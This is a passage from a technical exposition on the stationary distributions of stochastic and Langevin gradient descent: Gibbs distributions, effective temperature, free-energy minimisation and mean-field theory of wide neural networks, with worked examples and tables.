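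Jastrzębski and colleagues assume C = H near a minimum of a network's loss and find an average loss of η/(4B) times the sum of the curvatures. Steep directions therefore account for most of the excess loss, whereas in a Gibbs distribution on a quadratic loss every direction contributes T/2. Huang and Deng report that the noise tends to align with the Hessian in many overparameterised networks, but caution that the approximation behind this can be poor.

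If the principal directions of C and H differ, the stationary covariance Σ solves

HΣ + ΣH = (η/B)C,

an equation due to Mandt, Hoffman and Blei that Yokoi and Sato restate. It assumes Gaussian noise of constant covariance and a quadratic loss. Earlier measurements on two image classifiers found that networks often violate both conditions.

### An energy other than the loss

The bottom row of the table is still a Gibbs distribution, but its energy is proportional to θ₁² + θ₂² instead of L. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, make a general statement out of this. They assume that SGD, in its continuous-time form, has a unique stationary density p*, set T = η/(2B), and define a potential

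Φ(θ) = −T log p*(θ).

If Φ is defined as −T log p* up to a constant, where p* is the stationary density, then p* is exp(−Φ/T)/Z by construction, and training lowers the average of Φ minus T times the entropy. This is mostly relabelling, since every positive density has such a potential and relative entropy to the stationary density falls under any diffusion. Chaudhari and Soatto prove that Φ equals the loss L only if the noise covariance is a constant multiple of the identity. Otherwise SGD still minimises a free energy, but its energy term is Φ rather than the loss whose gradient SGD follows.

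They also maintain that Φ depends only on the network and the data, so that η and B affect nothing but the temperature. For a quadratic loss with constant noise this is right. It fails for a single weight whose noise has variance proportional to D(θ). The zero-current density from the previous section then gives

Φ = ∫ L′/D dθ + T log D,

and the last term contains T. Changing the step size changes the energy as well as the temperature, though the effect fades as T goes to zero.

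Minibatch noise in real networks can be far from isotropic. Chaudhari and Soatto computed C for small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. The rank of C was between 0.3 and 2 per cent of the number of weights, and its eigenvalues barely changed between 20 per cent of the way through training and the end. The rank can never exceed the number of training examples, so a network with more weights than examples always has directions without any minibatch noise.

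Anisotropic noise can also keep probability circulating after the density has stopped changing, a state physicists call a non-equilibrium steady state. For a quadratic loss, this happens when the principal directions of C differ from those of H, so there is no circulation if C equals H. Chaudhari and Soatto looked for loops by training a small network on shrunken digit images for 100,000 passes through the data. The weights stayed correlated over very long times, and their changes from one pass to the next had slow periodic components. Slow drift along flat directions would also produce long correlations, so the evidence for loops is weaker than the evidence for low rank.

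### Noise that changes from place to place

Suppose a single weight can move between two minima separated by a barrier. The left minimum lies 0.10 below the top of the barrier and the right one 0.06 below it. Let η/B = 0.01. If C = 1 everywhere, the temperature is 0.005, and the weight spends about e⁸, or 3,000, times as long on the left. If C is 0.5 on the right, the temperature there is 0.0025. The barrier height divided by the temperature is then 0.10/0.005 = 20 on the left and 0.06/0.0025 = 24 on the right. Apart from factors that depend on the shape of the basins, the weight now spends about e⁴, or 55, times as long on the right, even though that minimum is higher, because the weaker noise there carries it over the barrier less often.

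With many weights there is usually no such formula. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) uses large deviations theory, which estimates the probability of rare events such as a long climb against the gradient. It uses these estimates to work out which critical points SGD visits more often in the long run, and by how much. In a two-dimensional example, it compares the prediction with 1,000 samples of SGD after 20,000 steps at η = 0.01.

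Exact stationary distributions exist for a few models. In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025), the simplest is linear regression with one weight v and loss (vx − y)². Far from the minimum, the variance of the gradient grows like v², so a weight that strays far receives larger kicks. The density then has a power-law tail,

p(v) ~ |v|^(−a), with a = 2 + (B/η) × E[x²]/Var[x²].

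For standard Gaussian inputs this is a = 2 + B/(2η). The exponent is 7 at η/B = 0.1 and 3 at η/B = 0.5, where the variance of v becomes infinite. By contrast, a Gibbs distribution with this quadratic loss as its energy has Gaussian tails at every β. The formula comes from the continuous-time equation, which is only a rough approximation at such large steps. For batches of one example, the exact update already gives v infinite variance at η = 1/3.

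Step size and batch size determine the tail only in this single-layer case. When v is the product of two trained weights, the exponent is 7/2 regardless of the data, η and B, and it rises towards 5 as the number of factors grows. Noise also affects the two-weight model in a way that a temperature could not. Above a critical value of η/B, both weights collapse to zero. This value is 1/3 for y = x + ε, with x and ε independent standard Gaussians. As η/B rises towards the critical value, the fluctuations of the weights shrink, which Ziyin and colleagues call fluctuation inversion.

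The model f(x) = u·w·x from the previous section has no Gibbs distribution, because doubling u and halving w leaves it unchanged. Injected Gaussian noise pushes the weights along this direction without limit, but minibatch noise cannot, because this rescaling leaves the loss on every example unchanged. The difference u² − w² stays constant under gradient descent but decays to zero under SGD. The stationary distribution therefore lies on the lines |u| = |w|, which have no area in the plane. Its entropy over the full weight space is −∞, so a free energy containing that entropy would be infinite.

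Heavy tails in the gradient noise itself are a separate and disputed matter. Huang and Deng describe studies that model this noise with Lévy processes, which make occasional very long jumps. Others attribute the heavy tails to noise that depends on the weights or, in language models, to the skewed frequencies of words.

### A temperature defined by response

A system can have a useful temperature without having a Gibbs distribution. At equilibrium, temperature is the factor that relates a weight's response to a small push to its fluctuations without the push. *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Mignacco and Urbani, 2021) uses this relation to define an effective temperature for SGD. It studies a single-layer classifier on two spherical Gaussian clouds of points, with equations that become exact as the numbers of weights and examples grow together. When no setting of the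 weights can satisfy every example, the ratio of response to fluctuation is practically the same at all time differences. SGD then has one well-defined effective temperature, although its stationary state is not an equilibrium.

This temperature rises with the step size, as expected, but it does not change monotonically with batch size. It is zero when the batch contains all the examples, rises to a peak as the batch shrinks, and falls again when the batch is very small. This shape arises partly because the update sums the gradients over the batch instead of averaging them. If each example is included with probability b, the variance of the sum is proportional to b(1 − b), which is zero at b = 0 and b = 1. The variance of an average is proportional to (1 − b)/b, which falls steadily as the batch grows. The peak therefore does not refute the rule T ∝ η/B, which concerns averaged gradients,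 but whether smaller batches give a higher temperature depends on what one holds fixed.

When the classifier can fit every training example, the effective temperature falls to zero by the end of training, because an example it already fits contributes no gradient and therefore no noise.

### Batch noise disappears as the step shrinks

The temperature T = ησ²/(2B) is proportional to the step size η, which goes to zero in the theory of wide networks. In a network whose output is the average of N neurons, the gradient with respect to one neuron is of order 1/N, and the step is made N times larger to compensate. Each step then moves a neuron by an amount of order η, with a batch error of the same order. Over a unit of time, the 1/η independent errors add up to order √η, which vanishes as η goes to zero. Injected noise has size √(2ηT) per step with T fixed, so its total over the same time does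 not depend on η. The table uses σ = 1, B = 1 and T = 0.01.

| η | Batch noise per step | Its variance per unit time | Injected noise per step | Its variance per unit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0045 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 0.02 |

Minibatch noise and injected noise have equal variance per step at a learning rate of η = 2TB/σ², which is 0.02 here. Below that, injected noise dominates. Reducing the batch size B cannot keep the two comparable as η goes to zero, because B cannot go below one. This is why mean-field theorems with an entropy term, such as those of Mei and colleagues, add Gaussian noise explicitly.

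Even if minibatch noise persisted, it would not act as a temperature, because all neurons see the same batch. Langevin noise is independent across neurons, which spreads out the neuron-level distribution. Under minibatch noise, two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so a point mass in the neuron-level distribution remains a point mass and its entropy stays at −∞.

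Mignacco and Urbani find the same vanishing temperature in their model. They call the usual continuous-time equation for SGD ill-defined, because it takes the learning rate to zero in the drift but keeps it finite in the noise. They study a variant, persistent SGD, in which an example that enters the batch stays, on average, for a fixed amount of training time instead of a single step. This correlates the gradient errors in successive steps, which gives the algorithm a proper continuous-time limit. The effective temperature rises with the time examples stay in the batch.

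Batch noise may still matter in practice, where the step size is finite, but the entropy term cannot be derived from SGD in the limit of small steps.

### Measuring the free energy of trained networks

One reply to these objections is to leave the noise alone and ask whether trained networks behave as if they minimised a free energy. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, do this with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They trained it with many fixed learning rates and batches of 128 for 1.6 million steps, and measured the average loss U and the entropy S once each run had settled. They do not assume a formula for the temperature. For each learning rate they look for a T such that U − TS is smaller at that run than at all the others, which amounts to

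T = dU/dS

along the sequence of runs. Their hypothesis passes if such a T exists and rises with the learning rate.

A small network, which could not fit all the training images, passed the test over a wide range of learning rates. A network with eight times as many channels passed at moderate rates, between about 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates, its loss and entropy both kept falling and the estimated temperature decayed towards zero.

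The temperature vanishes for the same reason as in the single-layer classifier. If the network can fit every example, all the individual gradients are zero at the optimum. A toy model on a sphere illustrates this. Each training example is a great circle, and its loss is the squared distance from the plane of that circle. Two great circles always meet, and SGD converges exactly to a meeting point. Three generally have no common point, so SGD keeps fluctuating around a minimum of the total loss. Langevin noise would keep the weights moving in both cases.

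Passing the test does not show that SGD minimises U − TS, because the test compares the runs only with one another and not with all possible distributions. The loss with curvatures 100 and 1 is an example. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, both weights have variance v = η/(2B), so the loss is 101v/2 and the entropy is log v plus a constant. Hence dU/dS = 101v/2, which is positive and rises with η, so the runs pass the test. At v = 0.0001 this gives T = 0.00505, the mean of the two directional temperatures, 0.01 and 0.0001. But a Gibbs distribution with variances 0.00001 and 0.001 has the same entropy and a loss of only 0.001, so SGD has not minimised U − TS here for any positive T.

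The entropy measurement is also rough. The estimator computes distances between 1,000 points in weight space from one run, which span at most 999 of its thousands of directions. Sadrtdinov and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias and note that they varied only the learning rate and used SGD without momentum.

### Networks with normalised weights

Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which make the output independent of the length of the weights that feed into them. If this holds for all the weights, only the direction of the weight vector matters. In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) derive the temperature for such networks and find that it is no longer proportional to step size over batch size.

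Let r be the length of the weight vector and d the number of weights. Doubling r halves the gradient and also halves the angle through which a perpendicular step of a given size turns the vector, so the direction moves with an effective step size of η/r². Gradients are always perpendicular to the weight vector, so noise lengthens it, while weight decay λ shortens it. If the batch gradient at r = 1 has noise variance σ² in each perpendicular direction, one step adds η²σ²(d − 1)/r² to r² and weight decay removes 2ηλr². The two balance at r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2λ).

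| What stays fixed during training | Final length r | Temperature of the direction |
|---|---|---|
| length r and step size η | r | ησ²/(2r²) |
| effective step size e = η/r², weight decay λ | √(eσ²(d − 1)/(2λ)) | eσ²/2 |
| step size η, weight decay λ | (ησ²(d − 1)/(2λ))^(1/4) | √(ηλσ²/(2(d − 1))) |

The last row describes standard training. Because σ² is proportional to 1/B, the temperature there is proportional to √(ηλ/B). Cutting weight decay by a factor of 100 makes the weight norm about three times larger and lowers the temperature tenfold.

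These are the temperatures of a Gibbs density exp(−L/T) only if the noise is isotropic over the sphere of directions. The proofs that SGD minimises U − TS at fixed length, or U − TS + λr²/2 with weight decay, need the same assumption. For real networks, Sadrtdinov and colleagues drop this assumption and replace the loss with the unknown potential of Chaudhari and Soatto. They keep a weaker assumption, that the total noise variance is the same whichever way the weight vector points, which is enough to derive the formula for r. The free energy then cannot be computed, and the network experiments do not test whether SGD minimises it.

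With isotropic noise added by hand to a three-dimensional toy loss, the measured loss and entropy matched the exact formulas. The main network experiment used a narrow ResNet-18, an image classifier, with 43,692 weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each of many combinations of η and λ, and estimated the entropy from 1,000 weight vectors saved 25 steps apart. The length r followed its formula except at large η and λ. They also tested a relation that the ideal-gas analogy implies for the entropy,

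∂S/∂(log η) − ∂S/∂(log λ) = (d − 1)/2,

and found that its two sides agreed to within about 3 per cent after smoothing.

The agreement is impressive as a measurement, but it isn't evidence for a Gibbs distribution. The entropy equals the entropy of the direction plus (d − 1) log r. Since r is proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4), the (d − 1) log r term contributes exactly (d − 1)/2 to the left-hand side. The direction contributes nothing if its distribution depends on η and λ only through their product, which it does because the effective step size η/r² is proportional to √(ηλ). This holds whether or not the stationary density is Gibbs.

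The noise variance σ² also varied with η and λ, mainly through their product, which suggests that runs with different settings end up in different regions of weight space. At λ = 0.1, the temperature computed from the measured σ² fell as η rose from 0.1 to about 0.3, and increased beyond that.

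## Wide networks, where the Gibbs distribution depends on itself

The Gibbs result for finite networks covers a two-layer network of N neurons if training injects Gaussian noise. It gives a density over all N × D weights, which is unwieldy when N is large. The neuron-level distribution ρ is a density over only D weights, and in an infinitely wide network it also has a Gibbs form. But the energy of one neuron depends on the distribution of all the others, so ρ appears on both sides of the Gibbs formula.

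Mei and colleagues (2018) use the free energy

F(ρ) = ½R(ρ) + (λ/2) ∫ ‖θ‖² ρ(θ) dθ − H(ρ)/β,

where R is the expected squared loss as a function of ρ. Write G(ρ) for the first two terms, so that F = G − T × H. If G were the average of some fixed function of θ, the Gibbs variational principle would apply directly. It isn't, because R contains a double integral over pairs of neurons.

### The energy of one neuron

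Replace a small fraction ε of the neurons in ρ by neurons drawn from another distribution ρ′. To first order, G changes in proportion to ε. The first variation of G is the function Ψ(θ; ρ) that gives this change as an integral:

G(ρ + ε(ρ′ − ρ)) − G(ρ) ≈ ε ∫ Ψ(θ; ρ) (ρ′(θ) − ρ(θ)) dθ.

It plays the part of a gradient, with one component for every weight value θ. Adding a constant to Ψ makes no difference, since ρ′ − ρ integrates to zero. For the squared loss, putting the mixture into the formula for R and keeping the terms of order ε gives

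Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(θ′) dθ′ + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The ½ in front of R cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating a square. With the definitions of V and U written out, this becomes

Ψ(θ; ρ) = E[(f(x; ρ) − y) φ(x; θ)] + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The first term is the average product of the network's current error and the neuron's output. It raises the energy of neurons that are active where the network's output is too high and lowers the energy of those active where the output is too low. If the network fits every example, this term is zero for all θ and only weight decay is left.

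For N neurons, Chizat shows that N times the gradient of G with respect to θᵢ equals ∇Ψ at θᵢ. Gradient descent on G with its step size multiplied by N therefore moves each neuron down the gradient of Ψ. However, the average of Ψ over the neurons is not G, because it counts each pair's interaction twice.

### The self-consistent Gibbs equation

Let ρ* minimise F. Mei and colleagues first show that ρ* is positive almost everywhere. If it were zero on some region, moving a fraction ε of the mass into that region would change G by order ε but raise the entropy by about ε log(1/ε), which is much larger when ε is small. The free energy would fall, so ρ* could not have been the minimiser.

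Mass can therefore be added or removed at any θ. Let ν be a small change in the density that integrates to zero. The derivative of ρ log ρ is log ρ + 1, and the 1 drops out against ν, so F is stationary only if

∫ [Ψ(θ; ρ*) + T log ρ*(θ)] ν(θ) dθ = 0

for every such ν. This forces the bracket to have the same value at every θ:

Ψ(θ; ρ*) + T log ρ*(θ) = constant.

Solving for the density gives

ρ*(θ) = exp(−βΨ(θ; ρ*))/Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−βΨ(θ; ρ*)) dθ.

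Here ρ*, the density of the neurons, appears on both sides of the equation, because it determines the network's errors, which determine the energy. The Gibbs formula is therefore an equation to solve for ρ*, rather than the explicit solution it would be with a fixed energy. Mei and colleagues call it the Boltzmann fixed point condition.

Ψ depends on ρ only through the network's outputs on the training inputs. With n training examples, the equation therefore reduces to n equations in n unknowns, which are the network's errors on each example. These equations are still hard to solve because each contains an integral over D weights.

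### A case with a single unknown

With one example there is only one number to find. Take linear neurons φ(x; θ) = θx with a single weight each, and the example x = 1 with label y. The network's output is the mean m of ρ, and

Ψ(θ; ρ) = (m − y)θ + λθ²/2.

Completing the square shows that exp(−βΨ)/Z is a Gaussian with mean (y − m)/λ and variance 1/(βλ). The mean of this Gaussian must equal the m that went into it, so m = (y − m)/λ, and hence

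m = y/(1 + λ).

For y = 1, λ = 0.1 and β = 100, ρ* is a Gaussian with mean 0.909 and variance 0.1. The weights have a standard deviation of 0.32, but the output is fixed at 0.909 because independent fluctuations average out over infinitely many neurons. The output is below 1 only because of weight decay. β has no effect on the output, but this is specific to linear neurons, for which only the mean weight matters.

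Repeated substitution, in which the mean of the Gibbs density computed from one guess for m becomes the next guess, can fail to solve the equation. Starting from 0.9, close to the answer, it gives 1, then 0, then 10, then −90. It overshoots because all the neurons respond fully to an error that a slight movement would have removed. In training the neurons move gradually, and the mean follows dm/dt = y − (1 + λ)m and converges to y/(1 + λ) from any starting point.

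### Why there is only one solution

Mei and colleagues prove that a minimiser exists if λ is positive and both V and U are bounded and change at a bounded rate. As in a finite network, weight decay is necessary because without it Ψ would be bounded and Z infinite.

The minimiser of F is unique because F is strictly convex. The function r log r is strictly convex, so −H is strictly convex in ρ, and G is convex because the network's output is linear in ρ. If two different distributions both minimised F, their equal mixture would have a lower free energy than either, which is a contradiction.

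This leaves open whether the Gibbs equation has further solutions that are not minimisers. To exclude them, suppose ρ₁ and ρ₂ both solve it. Take logarithms of the two equations, subtract, multiply by ρ₁ − ρ₂ and integrate. The constants drop out, and

∫ (log ρ₁ − log ρ₂)(ρ₁ − ρ₂) dθ = −β E[(f(x; ρ₁) − f(x; ρ₂))²].

The left-hand side is never negative because the logarithm is increasing, and the right-hand side is never positive. Both are therefore zero, so ρ₁ = ρ₂.

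Without convexity, the solution may not be unique, as in the mean-field model of a magnet. Each particle has the value +1 or −1, and the energy is G = −Jm²/2, where m is the average value and J > 0 is the strength of the attraction. This energy is concave in the distribution. The self-consistent equation is m = tanh(βJm), and for βJ = 2 its solutions are −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The free energy is lowest at ±0.96, while m = 0 is stationary but not a minimum. If βJ is at most 1, the only solution is m = 0, so strong enough noise can restore uniqueness even without convexity. Neurons trained on the squared loss interact in the opposite way, since agreement between their outputs raises the energy.

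### Bounding the distance to the minimum

The density computed in each round of substitution has a use even though the substitution itself can diverge. Nitanda and colleagues call

p_ρ(θ) = exp(−βΨ(θ; ρ))/Z(ρ)

the proximal Gibbs distribution of ρ. The neurons would settle into it if their energy were frozen in its present form. Only ρ* coincides with its own proximal Gibbs distribution. Nitanda and colleagues and Chizat independently proved that, for any ρ,

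T × KL(ρ‖ρ*) ≤ F(ρ) − F(ρ*) ≤ T × KL(ρ‖p_ρ).

The proof needs only the fact that a convex function lies above its tangents,

G(ρ′) ≥ G(ρ) + ∫ Ψ(θ; ρ)(ρ′ − ρ) dθ.

Use it once with the tangent at ρ* and once with the tangent at ρ:

∫ Ψ(θ; ρ*)(ρ − ρ*) dθ ≤ G(ρ) − G(ρ*) ≤ ∫ Ψ(θ; ρ)(ρ − ρ*) dθ.

Then subtract T(H(ρ) − H(ρ*)) throughout, which turns the middle into F(ρ) − F(ρ*). On the right, Ψ(θ; ρ) equals −T log p_ρ minus a constant, and the constant cancels. What remains is

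F(ρ) − F(ρ*) ≤ T × KL(ρ‖p_ρ) − T × KL(ρ*‖p_ρ),

and dropping the last term gives the upper bound. On the left, Ψ(θ; ρ*) equals −T log ρ* minus a constant, which leaves T × KL(ρ‖ρ*).

If the energy does not depend on ρ, then p_ρ = ρ* and both inequalities become the exact formula for a single network. For the squared loss, the lower bound misses a term that one can write down:

F(ρ) − F(ρ*) = T × KL(ρ‖ρ*) + ½ E[(f(x; ρ) − f(x; ρ*))²].

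In the linear example, let ρ be a Gaussian with the right variance, 0.1, but with mean 0. Its proximal Gibbs distribution has mean 10. The lower bound is 0.041, the true gap is 0.455 and the upper bound is 5.0. Each value is (1 + λ)/λ = 11 times the one before, so the bounds are loose when weight decay is weak. The optimal mean, 0.909, lies between 0 and 10. When Nitanda and colleagues trained a network of tanh neurons with one weight each, ρ and p_ρ also approached ρ* from opposite sides.

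The upper bound depends only on the current distribution, not the unknown ρ*, so we can use it to test how close training is to the minimum. Nitanda and colleagues also show that, for training on a finite data set, the bound equals the gap between the training problem and its convex dual. Computing it still requires Z(ρ), an integral over D weights.

### Training an infinitely wide network

In the limit, each neuron follows

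dθ = −∇Ψ(θ; ρ_t) dt + √(2/β) dW,

where ρ_t is the distribution of θ itself at time t. This is mean-field Langevin dynamics. The density obeys

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ(θ; ρ)) + TΔρ,

which looks like the Fokker–Planck equation but is nonlinear, since the energy landscape shifts as the neurons move.

The free energy falls all the same. By the definition of the first variation, G changes at the rate ∫ Ψ (∂ρ/∂t) dθ. Integration by parts, as for a fixed energy, then gives

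dF/dt = −∫ ‖∇Ψ(θ; ρ) + T∇ log ρ‖² ρ dθ.

(Mei and colleagues have an additional factor 2ξ(t) on the right. The 2 arises because their update follows the gradient of R rather than ½R, and ξ describes a step size that varies over time.)

By this formula, training without noise stops as soon as ∇Ψ = 0 wherever there are neurons. Mei and colleagues show that at a global minimum of the risk, all the neurons must sit where Ψ is lowest. Neurons can therefore get stuck at a stationary point of Ψ while places with lower Ψ stay empty. With noise, ρ is positive everywhere, so training stops only when ∇Ψ + T∇ log ρ = 0 over the whole space. Then ρ solves the Gibbs equation, whose only solution is ρ*.

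Mei and colleagues prove convergence under fairly strong conditions. The labels and the function φ must be bounded, V and U must have four continuous derivatives with suitable bounds, and λ must be positive. The initial distribution must have finite free energy, which excludes starting all neurons at the same point. Under these conditions, ρ_t converges weakly to ρ*, meaning that the average of every bounded continuous function of θ under ρ_t converges to its average under ρ*. The theorem also bounds the risk of ρ* in terms of β, but it gives no rate of convergence.

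Boundedness is the most restrictive condition. It excludes ReLU neurons and, even if σ is bounded, φ = aσ(w·x + b) when training can make the output weight a arbitrarily large. The linear example also violates it, but its answer can be computed directly.

*Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* removes the restriction to the squared loss and allows any convex G whose first variation is smooth enough and has a bounded gradient in θ. If the loss ℓ(f, y) is convex in the output f, the derivative of ℓ with respect to f replaces the error f − y in Ψ, and the Gibbs equation keeps its form. Convergence holds in the Wasserstein distance, which is stronger than weak convergence, if the initial distribution has a finite moment of some order above two.

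The proof uses LaSalle's invariance principle, whereas that of Mei and colleagues relies on an inequality for Gaussian distributions. The free energy must be constant along any trajectory that starts from a limit point of the dynamics. Since it falls from any distribution other than ρ*, every limit point is ρ*. Unlike earlier work on equations of this kind, the proof does not require the interaction between particles to be weak. The result covers networks with one hidden layer, a smooth bounded activation, and output weights that pass through a bounded truncation function, a technical device that ordinary training does not include.

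### A factor of two in the printed noise

The noise mismatch in the 2018 paper, mentioned earlier, lies between the update and the limiting equation. In the notation used here, the printed update is

θᵢ ← (1 − 2λs)θᵢ + 2s(y − f(x; θ))∇φ(x; θᵢ) + √(2s/β) g,

and the printed limiting equation, for a constant step size, is

∂ρ/∂t = 2∇·(ρ∇Ψ) + (2/β)Δρ.

The update and the equation have the same drift, since both move a neuron by −2∇Ψ per unit of time, but their noise differs. The update adds noise of variance 2/β per unit of time, whereas the equation's noise has variance 4/β, because a diffusion term cΔρ corresponds to a variance of 2c. The density exp(−βΨ)/Z is stationary for the equation, but the update as printed corresponds to exp(−2βΨ)/Z. In the linear example, the update would give the weights a variance of 0.05 instead of 0.1.

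The consistent noise term is √(4s/β) g. Setting η = 2s then gives a step −η∇Ψ with noise √(2η/β) g, the convention used by Chizat, by Nitanda and colleagues, and in the equations above. The supplement to the 2018 paper has the same mismatch. The mismatch changes only the constants in the theorems, because 2β is another inverse temperature.

### Networks with finitely many neurons

A real network has finite width, takes finite steps and sees random examples. Mei and colleagues (2018) bound the combined error for training that uses each example only once. Let ε be the step size. Up to time t, the risk of the N-neuron network differs from R(ρ_t) by at most

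C e^(Ct) √(max(1/N, ε)) [√(D + log(N/ε)) + z]

with probability at least 1 − exp(−z²), where C depends on the bounds assumed for φ, V and U but not on N or D.

The proof pairs each neuron with an imaginary copy that starts at the same place and receives the same injected noise, but moves as if it belonged to the infinitely wide network. The copies are therefore independent of one another. A real neuron drifts away from its copy because N neurons only approximate ρ_t, the steps have finite size, and the examples are random. Neurons that have drifted distort Ψ for all the others, so the gap grows at a rate proportional to its size, which produces the factor e^(Ct). Probabilists call this result propagation of chaos, meaning that neurons that start out independent remain nearly independent.

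For D = 100, N = 10,000, ε = 0.0001 and z = 0, the part of the bound that does not involve C is 0.11. The bound grows exponentially with t, so whenever t increases by 1/C, N must grow and ε must shrink by a factor of e², about 7.4, to keep the bound the same. Mei and colleagues do not expect a better bound under such general assumptions, because these allow unstable dynamics. To combine the two theorems, they fix a training time t, independent of N, that is long enough for ρ_t to come close to ρ*, and then require N and 1/ε to be at least a constant times D e^(Ct).

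Mei and colleagues (2019) show that the required width does not depend on D if the output weights are held fixed, although the step size must still be much smaller than 1/D. If training also changes the output weights, the injected noise can make some of them very large. The bound for that case depends on D and grows doubly exponentially in t, so it is useful only for times much shorter than log log N.

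The linear example can be solved exactly at any width, which shows how the two kinds of Gibbs distribution fit together. The network-level distribution is a Gaussian over N weights, at inverse temperature Nβ. Every weight has mean y/(1 + λ), as in the limit. The variance of one weight is

(1/(βλ)) × (1 − 1/(N(1 + λ))),

and any two weights have a slight negative correlation, because a rise in one leaves less error for the other to correct. The values below are for λ = 0.1 and β = 100.

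| N | Variance of one weight | Correlation of two weights | Standard deviation of the output | The same for independent weights from ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0091 | – | 0.095 | 0.316 |
| 10 | 0.0909 | −0.100 | 0.030 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.0991 | −0.009 | 0.0095 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.0999 | −0.001 | 0.0030 | 0.010 |

As the network widens, the distribution of each weight quickly approaches ρ*, and the correlation between any two weights shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Yet at every width the output fluctuates only 0.30 times as much as it would with independent weights. Every weight is correlated with N − 1 others, so the combined effect on the output does not vanish. Propagation of chaos makes any fixed small group of neurons nearly independent, but it does not justify treating all N neurons as independent when calculating the output's fluctuations.

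### More than one hidden layer

The derivation needs the output to be linear in ρ but does not use the internal structure of φ. So φ(x; θ) can itself be a small deep network, with all its weights collected in θ. If φ is smooth and bounded, the same theorems apply to the average of many such networks trained together, a model that is wide only in the number of copies.

An ordinary deep network, in which every layer is wide, has a separate weight distribution for each layer, and its output is not jointly linear in these distributions. As a result, the loss can be non-convex. For example, suppose two successive layers of linear neurons have average weights m₁ and m₂, so that the output is m₁m₂x, and the network is trained on x = y = 1 with the loss ½(1 − m₁m₂)². The loss is zero at (m₁, m₂) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but ½ at their midpoint (0, 0).

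In each layer the Gibbs equation gives a Gaussian with variance 1/(βλ), and the means must satisfy

m₁ = (1 − m₁m₂)m₂/λ and m₂ = (1 − m₁m₂)m₁/λ.

For λ = 0.1 there are three solutions at every β: both means are 0, both are 0.949, or both are −0.949. Apart from terms equal for all three, the free energy is 0.5 at the first and 0.095 at the other two. If both layers start with mean zero, training leaves the means there. Injected noise doesn't move them, since it averages out over infinitely many neurons. In a finite network the means fluctuate by order 1/√N, and these fluctuations eventually push them away from zero.

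The uniqueness result and the convergence theorems above therefore do not apply to wide networks with several trained layers. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* defines networks of any depth but proves its training result only for one hidden layer. The network-level Gibbs distribution, however, can be derived for a finite network of any depth if its partition function is finite.

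## What the inverse temperature controls

At any finite β, a Gibbs distribution spreads over a region around the lowest-energy weights, so noisy training ends somewhat above the minimum energy. The gap depends on both β and the number of weights, so the noise at a given β can be negligible for a small model and overwhelming for a large one.

### The excess energy at a quadratic minimum

Take an energy with d weights and a single minimum, a quadratic bowl with positive curvature in every direction. Along a direction of curvature k, the weight is Gaussian with variance 1/(βk), as in the one-weight example. The average energy of this direction above the minimum is half the curvature times the variance, which is 1/(2β). The curvature cancels, because steep directions have smaller fluctuations but pay more for them. Over all directions, the average excess energy is

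d/(2β).

An excess of 0.01 thus requires β = 50 for one weight, 5,000 for a hundred weights and 5 million for a hundred thousand.

With many weights, the excess loss hardly varies between draws. Its standard deviation is √(d/2)/β for d weights, so with a hundred thousand weights and β = 5 million, about 97 per cent of draws have an excess within 1 per cent of the mean, 0.01. The density is highest at the minimum, but practically no draw is close to it, because so little of the volume is there.

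For a real network the formula can look absurd. A classifier with a million weights and 50,000 training examples has a Bayesian posterior at β = 50,000, which gives an excess of 10. Yet a classifier that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a loss of only log 10, about 2.3. The explanation is that the energy includes weight decay. If the loss has curvature h along some direction, the energy has curvature h + λ, and the loss receives only the fraction h/(h + λ) of that direction's 1/(2β). If 10,000 of the million directions have h far above λ and the loss is nearly flat along the rest, the loss exceeds its value at the minimum by about 0.1. The other 9.9 is in the weight decay term. (Minima where the energy itself is flatter than any quadratic follow a different rule.)

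Raginsky and colleagues bound the excess without assuming a quadratic minimum, or even a single one. Suppose that the gradient changes at a rate of at most K, and that θ·∇L(θ) ≥ m‖θ‖² − b for some positive m, which is the exact form of the dissipativity condition. Then for β ≥ 2/m, the average excess energy is at most

(d/(2β)) × log[(eK/m)(bβ/d + 1)].

The proof uses the identity that the average energy equals T × (H − log Z). The entropy H is at most that of a Gaussian with the same average squared length, and dissipativity limits this length. Z is at least the value it would have if the energy were a bowl of curvature K with the same minimum, because the energy never rises above this bowl. If the energy is a bowl centred at the origin with equal curvature in all directions, then K = m and b = 0, so the logarithm in the bound is 1 and the bound equals the exact value d/(2β).

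More training does not remove this excess. *RELTA-SGLD* (2026), which analyses a modified form of noisy gradient descent, bounds it by the sum of three terms. The first decays exponentially with the number of steps, the second is proportional to the step size, and the third, the temperature term, is of order d log(1 + β)/β and depends on neither.

### Neuron-level and network-level temperature

The formula d/(2β) seems to rule out wide networks, since d = N × D grows with the number of neurons. It does not, because the β of the wide-network theory refers to a single neuron. The corresponding update for N neurons is

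θᵢ ← θᵢ − η∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ) + √(2η/β) gᵢ.

Since ∇Ψ at θᵢ is N times the gradient of G, as the previous section noted, writing s = Nη gives for the whole weight vector

θ ← θ − s∇G(θ) + √(2s/(Nβ)) g.

This is ordinary noisy gradient descent on G with step size s and inverse temperature Nβ. Chizat writes the algorithm in this form, and Nitanda gives the resulting network-level density, exp(−NβG)/Z. For the squared loss, its exponent is minus

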